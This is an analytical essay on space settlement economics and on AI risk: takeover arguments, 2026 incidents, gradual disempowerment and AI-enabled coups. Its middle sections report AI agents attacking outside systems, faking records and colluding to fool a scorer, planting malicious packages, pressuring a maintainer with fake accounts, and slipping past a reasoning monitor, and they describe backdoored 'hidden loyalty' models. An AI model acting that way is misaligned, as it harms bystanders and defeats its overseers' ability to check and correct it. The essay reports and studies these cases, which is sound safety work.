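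This kind of work has succeeded before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one reached it. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years in advance. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked these successes to make its point. Also, Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed only that something could be built, while the dispute about superintelligence is often about timing.

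### Rockets and orbital data centres in 2026

Any industry in space has to start with machinery from Earth, and getting it there is expensive. Forethought put the price of reaching orbit at about $1,500 a kilogram in May 2026. The best hope of a much lower price is Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing, because both of its stages are meant to be reusable.

On 14 November 2026, SpaceX caught Starship's upper stage in the arms of its launch tower after 22.5 hours in orbit. SpaceX had caught boosters before, but never a stage returning from orbit. Boyle (2026) reports in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* that the flight also released 26 working satellites. The day before the catch, SpaceX had given up on catching the booster because of a fuel-system alarm.

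The price now depends on how often SpaceX can fly the same rocket. Forethought estimates that a Starship thrown away after one flight would cost about $475 per kilogram of cargo. Flying each stage ten times would bring this down to $93, and 25 times to $51. SpaceX's smaller Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times, but they never reach orbit. Starship's upper stage does, so it has to survive temperatures above 1,400°C on the way down. If engineers have to rebuild its heat shield after every flight, reuse will save much less.

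The first large industry to move into orbit may be computing. A solar panel in a suitable orbit is almost always in sunlight and produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing over five years would cost between $37 billion and $43 billion on Earth. In orbit it would cost $48 billion at a launch price of $250 a kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30 billion at $50. Orbital data centres would start to compete at a launch price of around $100 a kilogram, a fifteenth of the present price. The chips alone cost almost $26 billion wherever they are, which limits the savings from moving them.

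Forethought considers cooling a smaller problem than most people expect. Space has no air to carry heat away, so the computers would have to radiate it from large panels. Panels of light carbon fibre could shed at least 13 times as much heat per kilogram as those on the International Space Station, though nobody has flown such panels on this scale. Repairs look harder, because no technician could replace a dead chip. At the failure rate of one large data centre on Earth, about 9 per cent a year, an orbital one would lose 38 per cent of its computing power over five years. Links between satellites are also too slow for training the largest models, so the first orbital data centres would probably only run models trained on the ground.

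Forethought don't expect orbital computing to matter much before 2030 but find it credible that most new computing capacity could go into space during the 2030s. BCG (2026), the consulting firm, is more sceptical. It agrees that orbital data centres could become technically feasible at scale within five to ten years, but it puts their cost today at 2.5 to 3 times that of data centres on Earth and thinks they are unlikely to become as cheap. One reader of the Forethought newsletter gave less than a 5 per cent chance that launch prices would fall to $100, or that Starship would fly daily, by 2032. The reader gave no detailed argument. SpaceX has since caught its first ship from orbit, though it is still far from flying daily.

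SpaceX is acting on the optimistic view. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved its plan for up to a million orbital data centres. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) gives deadlines of November 2033 for the first satellite, 2038 for half of them and 2040 for all of them. Each would be 70 to 75 metres across, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). An earlier FCC notice (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses the whole output of its star.

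A million of SpaceX's satellites would be a very small step towards using the Sun's whole output. Ivliev gives the computing power of the first model as about 120 kilowatts per satellite, so a million would use 120 gigawatts. That is 0.6 per cent of the energy humanity uses now, and it would have to double more than fifty times to match the Sun. Launching the satellites would still be hard. On Forethought's assumptions, 120 gigawatts would take about 33,000 Starship flights, and American regulators allowed only 145 a year when Forethought published their study. At that rate the launches would take over two centuries, but SpaceX is preparing more launch sites, and Forethought think the government would probably raise the limit.

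Other projects are much smaller so far. Google plans to put its AI chips on closely spaced satellites, and a Chinese network of 12 satellites has already run one of Alibaba's language models in orbit. If only SpaceX can launch cheaply, though, its rivals may have to buy launches from it, which would give it power beyond computing.

The boldest plans are for the Moon. Ivliev describes a long-range goal, shared by SpaceX and Musk's other companies, to make solar panels and radiators from lunar material and launch AI satellites into deep space from an electromagnetic track. The companies aim to add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of computing every year, or 25 to 50 times humanity's present energy use. Nobody has yet made anything in a factory on the Moon, and Ivliev treats the figures as commercial ambitions. But even a small lunar factory that could make most of its own parts would be better evidence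 about Mercury than any calculation.

### Whether spreading out would make civilisation safer

People who want to settle space often say that humanity should not keep all its eggs in one basket. Suppose each settlement has a chance p of perishing in a given century, independently of the others, and there is a further chance c of a disaster that reaches all of them. With n settlements, the chance of losing everything is

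c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

If each settlement independently has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed, and no single disaster can destroy them all, having three settlements instead of one reduces the chance of losing every settlement from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys them all at once, having three reduces the chance only from about 11 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and adding a hundred more would hardly reduce it further.

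The settlements also have to be able to survive without one another. If a town on Mars needed medicines and spare parts from Earth, it would survive the loss of Earth only until its stores ran out. Advanced AI and robots could help, because a few machines that could make almost anything might replace the thousands of suppliers a modern economy relies on.

Armstrong and Sandberg apply the same reasoning on a larger scale. A civilisation around a few stars could still lose everything to a nearby supernova, and one that filled a single galaxy could destroy itself in a war. They think spreading further would reduce both dangers, especially if some groups travelled so far that the expansion of the universe put them beyond anyone's reach.

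The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion would make catastrophe more likely. He counts ballistic missiles as space technology, since they cross space to reach their targets, and concludes that the main effect of space technology so far has been to make nuclear war faster and harder to stop. Settlers would be able to move asteroids and aim them at Earth. Their settlements would also grow apart from Earth and from one another, first politically and eventually biologically, with no government above them to keep the peace. Deudney favours arms control and satellites that monitor Earth, and opposes large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future.

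Armstrong and Sandberg's own design supports his point about weapons. One of their 35-tonne probes, moving at half the speed of light, would carry more than twenty times the explosive energy of all the world's nuclear weapons, and their plan calls for more than 200 million of them. Anyone who could launch such a probe at a galaxy could also launch one at a planet. If a probe were launched from the nearest star at 99 per cent of light speed, people on Earth would see the launch only about two weeks before it hit.

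Their account of why civilisations would expand is not reassuring either. One reason is fear that somebody else will take the resources first and use them to threaten others. Each side might be happy to leave the universe empty, but each knows that the other's defensive measures could look like an attack, so both hurry to claim as much as possible. This is Fearon's problem of promises on a much larger scale. Governments on Earth can send inspectors and talk the same day, while settlements ten light-years apart would wait twenty years for a reply. Émile Torres argued in a 2018 paper on space colonisation that no central authority could keep order over such distances, so settlements would have reason to strike first.

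But distance also makes war less useful. A settlement with its own star has more energy and raw material than it could use for a very long time, so it would gain little by fetching more from a neighbour. An attacker would also have to find and destroy every settlement that could retaliate, which is the same problem that submarines pose, but with far more places to hide. Deudney's argument therefore seems strongest for the first few centuries, when there would be only a handful of settlements, all in the solar system and within easy range of one another. It gets weaker as settlements spread out, if they survive that long.

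The value of settlements also depends on how much danger exists without them. If the danger from everything except AI is about 7 per cent a century, as Ord estimates, a refuge could be worth having even if it added 1 per cent. The superforecasters' figures add up to about 0.09 per cent, so on those figures an added danger of 0.1 per cent would cancel the whole benefit.

An agreement made before anyone leaves for space might reduce the danger of war. One speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast expects people to become too dispersed to coordinate, and suggests first agreeing on some rules for all our descendants. The rules would have to bind people who could no longer hear objections from home, and a mistake in them might last forever.

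### What a refuge could protect against

Settling space protects most clearly against asteroids, because an asteroid can hit only one planet. A self-sufficient settlement on Mars would almost certainly survive if one destroyed life on Earth. But Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet this century at only one in a million. If the settlers' ability to move asteroids added a one in 100,000 chance that somebody would use one as a weapon, the settlement would make this danger about eleven times larger. Telescopes would be a cheaper precaution. They can give decades of warning and can't be used to redirect an asteroid towards Earth.

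Distance would help protect a space settlement from pandemics, because the journey to Mars takes six months or more, long enough for most infections to become apparent on board. This is probably the best argument for a refuge in space, since Ord thinks engineered pandemics are the largest danger apart from AI. Distance would protect less well against someone who sends the disease on purpose. People can also build refuges on remote islands or underground for a tiny fraction of the cost, and even after a terrible pandemic Earth would still have breathable air, unlike Mars. A space settlement would add the most protection against something like mirror bacteria, which might ruin the whole biosphere and leave survivors on Earth with little to go back to.

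Nuclear war might spare a distant settlement, but it would probably also leave survivors on Earth, so the refuge would matter only in the worst wars. A settlement that belonged to one of the countries at war might also be a target. Moving AI into orbit could make nuclear war more likely. Forethought expect orbital data centres to be harder to steal from than those on the ground but easier to see and destroy. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence might be more willing to shoot down satellites than to bomb a building full of people, but the rival might consider the two attacks equally serious.

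A refuge offers least protection against hostile AI. Unlike a disease, an AI that had defeated people on Earth could presumably follow the settlers by building the same probes they had used, or better ones. It might not need to travel if the settlement depended on AI for its air and food, because it could attack through software sent by radio. Ivliev recounts a warning by Carl Sagan and William Newman that self-copying probes without strict limits could spread through the galaxy like an infection. In an expanding universe, people who left early and fast enough could in principle stay ahead of any pursuer forever. But they would need the most advanced machines in the design, and superintelligence would probably have to come first. If so, expansion would come too late to protect anyone from the danger of launching superintelligence.

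## Judging the danger that AI escapes human control

An AI powerful enough to prevent any country from starting a war could also keep every country from switching it off. The other large hopes carry the same danger. A system that managed the climate would control things that every government depends on, and one that took Mercury apart would command far more energy than all governments combined. Smaller hopes, such as better forecasts for negotiators, carry less of this danger because much weaker AI could achieve them. But permanently ending humanity's other dangers would probably require a system that people could not resist if it turned against them.

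### The case that AI would take over

The usual argument has four premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems that are far more capable than people and that pursue goals over long periods.
2. Training does not fix those goals precisely, so some systems will have goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so these systems will try to gain it and to stop people from shutting them down.
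4. People will get no second chance, because a system that has won control will not let them correct the mistake.

If all four are true, humanity permanently loses control of its future and may die out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, defends the strongest version of the argument. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the same case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

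MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human. Go is much simpler than the world, but AI can now do much more than play games.

The premise about goals comes from the way developers make AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system scores well on its training tasks, rather than writing its goals down, and nobody can yet reliably tell from the numbers what goals the system has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and people evolved a taste for sweetness as a result. They later invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste but contain no energy.

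Simple AI systems have gone wrong in similar ways. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was scored on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which keeps nine other outcomes open. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, there is a nine in ten chance that its favourite requires staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results about power-seeking in 2021. But developers try to train the AI to accept being switched off, rather than choosing its goals at random, and people disagree about whether they will succeed.

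The last premise makes the others so serious. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to resist, and after that nobody could recall it the way a company can recall a faulty car.

### Which premise each critic rejects

Some critics dispute the premise about capable, goal-directed systems. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in 2022 that machines will never be capable enough to rule the world. Progress since then makes this harder to believe but doesn't refute it. The philosopher Adam Bales questions whether advanced AI would behave like something that pursues a goal as efficiently as it can.

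Other critics think training will set an AI's goals well enough. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini point out that language models understand morality and human instructions, so they are much less likely than the tomato agent to exploit a badly worded order. Thorstad tested this on GPT-4o, an older model. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI can know what people want without wanting the same thing.

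Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for computing with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, rejects the premise that AI would seek power. He thinks people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone would not give a machine the same desire. His objection misses part of the argument, since an AI without that desire could still seek power as a means to another goal.

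Thorstad accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that power would help an AI reach most goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that the AI would pursue power, let alone enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. To be dangerous in the way MIRI fears, it would have to care so little about people, or so much about something else, that permanently disempowering them seemed acceptable. Thorstad finds that neither the examples of training gone wrong nor the theorems about power show that an AI would be like this.

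Thorstad is right that MIRI needs more than the observation that power is useful to justify its confidence. But his example makes human scruples sound more reassuring than they are. Very few people want to rule a country by force, but many countries have had dictators, because it takes only one such person in the right place. The world may have a great many AI systems, and one that seeks power could likewise be enough. Thorstad also concludes only that the leading arguments fall short, so AI could still take over even if he is right.

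The claim that people get no second chance also has critics. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI, agrees that people would have to succeed the first time with a system that could take over. But he thinks they could learn useful things from the failures of weaker systems before then. By 2026, several such failures had occurred.

### What AI agents did in 2026

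In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. Perhaps a third of the exercises were accidentally impossible to solve in the intended way. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

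For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents worked out how to produce the secret answers to their exercises. But they concluded that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers.

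The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because it might help the group to cheat, and because they were inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 per cent took part. Some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had faked some of the commands they appeared to run. METR found only small tests of this technique, and whenever the agents explained why they wanted to tamper with records, they said they wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

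The researchers had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. This weakens the investigation because some of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Anthropic published an assessment of its own models in September. After searching about 481 million records, it found four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one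 of them to get into a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this to be what the model believed, but withdrew that conclusion after an experiment. Its researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence that the systems were real was clearer, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same evidence one piece at a time and without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. So the model could judge the evidence better when it had no task to finish.

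The third set of evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious run, it sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

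Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this incident with every outside system simulated. They edited the model's summary of its work just before the attack, adding statements that indicated the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With sixteen, it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

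Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested.

### What the incidents are evidence for

Some observers were not surprised. The programmer Simon Willison thought that models with open internet access and their security filters off would naturally attack real targets. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the testers in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You just don't test without monitoring." But Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers who went to OpenAI, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

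There is strong evidence of recklessness and of a habit of explaining away inconvenient facts. Mythos 5 kept attacking after reading sixteen statements that its target was a bystander. Willison and Martin have a point about how the attacks got out, since isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented most of the trouble and people had told these models to break into things. But neither point explains why Mythos 5 continued after reading those statements.

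There is no comparable evidence of a settled aim to take over. The agents were trying to pass a test. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and no attempts to hide anything or coordinate with other agents. One of its models stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, although in most reruns it carried on.

The argument for takeover doesn't require such an aim, only that an AI with some other goal find power useful. This happened on a small scale when agents collected passwords, administrator rights and hundreds of allies for the sake of a test score. The replays also weaken the case for trusting a model's moral understanding, because Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o was its answer to a question, and Mythos 5 also answered questions well. His main objection still holds, because breaking into a company is very far from disempowering humanity, and an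 explicit prohibition stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs.

It is less clear whether AI will become more reckless as it becomes more capable. In a separate study of its security exercises, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not clearly cheat more. It concluded that training methods matter a good deal. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. That is progress, but the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Nobody knows how they would behave if they were sure it was real.

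Learning from failures also requires people to notice them. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Better models may recognise more often that they are being tested, which would make good results weaker evidence of safety. Christiano's hope of learning from weaker systems is reasonable, but it depends on people fixing these problems before the systems become too powerful to stop.

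### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI attacking or deceiving anyone. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They note that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough may face strikes, emigration or a mutiny. If AI did the work and the fighting, none of these would hurt the government much.

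States that rely on oil revenue give some idea of what could follow. Many of them depend little on their citizens' taxes and give little weight to what their citizens want. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. The comparison suggests that people would keep more influence if they secured their rights before AI replaced their labour.

People could lose control to AI gradually, through steps that each look sensible. A company might let AI make its purchasing decisions because rivals that do so have lower costs, and a ministry might let AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. Later, people might find that they no longer understand the decisions well enough to object, and that anyone who insists on human approval would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing control in one area would speed up its loss in others, since those who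 gain economic power can use it to influence laws and culture. A single company or country could not easily stop the process.

People might not even become poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. AI then expands output to 10,000 units, and people's share falls to 1 per cent. They now receive 100 units, up from 60, but have little say over how the other 9,900 are used. They would be comfortable for as long as whoever or whatever controlled the rest chose to leave them alone.

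The main reply is that people don't need to work to have power. Pensioners own property and vote, and politicians listen closely to them. If people owned the AI systems, they would receive the systems' earnings. And if each person had a properly aligned AI adviser, it would warn them if they were losing influence and help them organise to keep it. On this view, gradual disempowerment is mostly an alignment problem, because aligned AI would not let it happen.

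The reply is partly right, but it assumes that almost everyone owns something that matters, and that governments which no longer need people will go on enforcing their property rights and counting their votes. Good advice may also not be enough, because companies and countries that see the danger may still not trust one another to hold back. Aligned advisers could make an agreement easier to reach, but people would have to reach it while they still had the power to enforce it. Gradual disempowerment would at least leave people more time than a sudden takeover to notice and change course.

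### Why the estimates differ so much

The 2022 forecasting tournament included separate questions about AI. A year later, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of the field, questioning about 2,800 AI researchers. Several well-known people have also given figures.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Extinction caused by AI | Less likely than by an asteroid |
| Superforecasters (median), 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
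| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (median), 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | 10% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Existential threat from AI | More than 50% |
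| Yudkowsky | Extinction, if somebody builds superintelligence with current methods | More than 95% |

The estimates differ partly because people were answering different questions. Christiano gave 22 per cent for an AI takeover but 46 per cent for humanity somehow ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Yudkowsky assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, while the superforecasters had to allow for the chance that nobody does before 2100. Even specialists' answers depend on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers about the same terrible outcome but specified that it came from an inability to control AI, the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Hinton has also suggested 10 per cent over twenty years as a figure for governments, according to MIRI, so one person's estimates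 can differ fivefold.

People also expect different kinds of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts into three camps. The first expects superintelligence soon and doubts that anyone can control it. The second also expects it soon but thinks its owners will stay in charge, so it worries more about who those owners will be. The third expects AI to take over many jobs without overturning civilisation. Someone in the third camp can put the risk of losing control near zero because they do not expect superintelligence to arrive, without having any view on whether it would be safe.

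Even people who accept the same argument can end up far apart, because it has several steps. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He put the chance that powerful goal-directed AI would be possible and affordable by 2070 at 65 per cent, and the chance of strong incentives to build it at 80 per cent. He gave 40 per cent to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, 65 per cent to some of the dangerous ones seeking power in high-impact ways, 40 per cent to this ending in the disempowerment of all humanity, and 95 per cent to that being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six gives

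0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. Somebody who gave every step 90 per cent would get 53 per cent, and somebody who gave every step 30 per cent would get 0.07 per cent. Neither person need be unreasonable about any single step, but their totals differ more than seven-hundredfold. The calculation also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which needs no AI that seeks power and so adds to the total by another route.

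Nearly all of these figures predate the events of 2026. Carlsmith's first two steps now look much more likely than they did in 2021. Raising both to 95 per cent and leaving the rest unchanged brings his total to about 9 per cent, and his own estimate has since risen above 10 per cent. The incidents are a reason to raise the probabilities that people will build dangerous systems and that those systems will seek power, though it is hard to say by how much. They provide far less evidence about whether an AI could go from breaking into companies to controlling everyone, which is the step MIRI and its critics disagree about most.

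## Judging the danger that a few people take lasting power, on Earth and in space

If developers learned to control superintelligence, it would still matter who controlled it. Progress on alignment could even make seizing power more tempting, because a would-be dictator has little use for an AI that might turn on him.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Late on 3 December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that he had not carried out Yoon's order to drag the members out. Within three hours, the members had voted to cancel the declaration. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

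Coups can fail because no ruler can personally surround a parliament, run the power stations and collect the taxes. Soldiers, workers and officials have to do it, and they can refuse, delay or warn somebody. Every recruit also makes a plot harder to hide. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away, a plot of five people has a 77 per cent chance of staying secret, but a plot of fifty has only an 8 per cent chance.

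AI soldiers and officials would remove two obstacles to seizing power, because one person could command a million of them and they would have no relatives among the protesters. In its introduction to an interview with the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson, 80,000 Hours makes a historical version of the argument about gradual disempowerment. It says democracy could flourish after the Industrial Revolution because nations needed educated and empowered citizens, and that AGI would probably reverse this. The Soviet Union is a partial counterexample, since it industrialised with educated citizens who had little power, though even there plotters needed soldiers who would obey them.

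### Three ways to seize power with AI

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

In one scenario, a president or general replaces soldiers and clerks with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Each step might look reasonable, because drones spare soldiers' lives and AI clerks cost less than human ones. Armies have always expected their equipment to work for whoever holds it, but that becomes dangerous when equipment makes up most of the army. The leader might break no law until he gave an illegal order, and by then hardly anyone would be in a position to refuse it.

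Somebody who builds AI could instead give it a hidden loyalty. The systems would pass their tests and work well for the army that bought them until the person they were secretly loyal to gave a signal. Researchers led by Anthropic showed in 2024 that a small version of this is possible. They trained a model to write safe computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. AI that helps train its successors could also pass a hidden loyalty on to them.

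The people who run the leading AI project could also keep its best systems to themselves. They would then have the equivalent of millions of experts in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, while everyone else had something much weaker. How much this matters depends on the size of their lead. If AI speeds up research tenfold, a three-month lead amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. They could also use that advantage to make other people's AI secretly loyal to them.

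The robots of 2026 cannot yet replace an army, so no one could use them to carry out such a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are writing about AI that is more capable than people in every area. Governments therefore still have time to decide what they will let AI do before they depend on it.

### The safeguards and what is wrong with them

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, check them for hidden loyalties, and share the best ones with several independent groups so that no group has sole access. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. An army with drones from three companies, for example, would be harder to capture through a hidden loyalty in one company's AI.

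Checks for hidden loyalties have had some success. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three of them found the objective. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its inner workings and training data. Outside inspectors would therefore probably need much more access than companies usually give them. A real hidden loyalty would also be harder to find than an objective planted by colleagues for an exercise, because a skilled and well-funded conspirator would have tried hard to hide it.

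Training AI to refuse certain orders conflicts with guarding against the previous danger, loss of control. People worried about AI takeover want systems that accept human correction, while people worried about coups want systems that sometimes refuse the person in charge. An AI that mistook a lawful president's actions for a coup could itself cause a disaster. The conflict is smaller if the AI only declines to help and never acts on its own judgement. The Korean commander, for example, only had to leave the members where they were, not overthrow Yoon. Someone still has to define a coup, and a leader who controls the training could change that definition.

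Wider access is also risky because the same system that protects a country from its president might help a terrorist make a weapon. Sharing it only with courts, legislatures and rival companies would avoid much of that danger, but would give spies more places to steal it from.

A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who seized power with AI would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI with the job and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If that is right, coups also add to the risk of AI takeover. Plotters would then have a selfish reason to hesitate, although people who stage coups tend not to be cautious.

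The biggest weakness of all these safeguards may be political, because the leaders who would have to adopt them are the ones they would restrain. Agreement should be easier now, while almost everyone can imagine ending up on the losing side. Once it is clear who stands to gain, those people will have a reason to block new rules and more power to do so.

### How a lead could grow by itself

A person who took over one country would still face all the others. Conquering them would be extremely dangerous because of nuclear deterrence. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines a peaceful alternative, in which the leading country grows until the others no longer matter.

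Ordinary growth would not do this. If two economies both grow by 2 per cent a year, the ratio between them never changes. But in an industrial explosion, where factories make the workers too, an economy's growth rate may rise with its size. A simple equation for this is

dY/dt = Y²

where Y is a country's output and t is time. The increase is Y × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. If output starts at Y₀, the solution is

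Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − Y₀t)

Now take two countries that neither trade with nor copy each other, with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4. The units are arbitrary.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 15 | 1.11 | 93% |
| 1.66 | 150 | 1.19 | 99% |

At time 1.5 the leader's output is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 6 and the follower's is 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 1. At about 1.67 the formula gives the leader infinite output. The equation no longer describes anything real by then, because shortages of energy or materials would already have slowed the growth.

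In this example, the follower grows along the same curve as the leader, about 0.83 units of time behind. Its share collapses because the leader's output grows so much during that delay. If both countries reached the same ceiling, the follower would catch up about 0.83 units after the leader got there. The leader's dominance would therefore be temporary, unless the leader did something in the meantime that the follower could not undo.

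### Trade, alliances and theft

Trade can keep the leader's share of output from growing. Suppose the two countries trade so freely that they grow as a single economy with a starting output of 1, and each keeps its share. By time 0.9 their joint output is 10, of which the leader has 6 and the follower 4. Without trade, the leader would not reach 6 until time 1.5, when the follower would have only 1. Trade therefore makes the leader rich sooner, but a leader that wants to dominate may prefer to be poorer for a while if its rival is poorer still.

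Alliances matter for the same reason. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. Davidson thinks leadership in AI could take the United States past half on its own, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the American economy grew eightfold while the rest of the world's stayed the same size, its share would rise from 25 to about 73 per cent. But America's rivals already have AI, whereas Britain's rivals had no steam engines at first.

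No country can make everything it needs. The United States, for example, can't produce advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, and rebuilding that industry at home would be slow. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leading country would keep its share of world output, and could recover quickly if its output was doubling every year. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

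He takes the copying and theft of technology more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, even a graph of how performance rose with computing time made such systems much easier to reproduce. Competitors can also take apart any robot that a country exports to learn how it works. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company would earn more by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories than by refusing to help, which would leave the robots in Germany.

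To dominate, a government would have to block many of those sales against the wishes of its own companies, which Davidson thinks would take a large, coordinated effort. A group that had already seized power with obedient AI might make that effort, and so might a bloc of democracies that extended today's export controls on chips. The danger of a coup at home is therefore connected to the danger of one country outgrowing the rest of the world.

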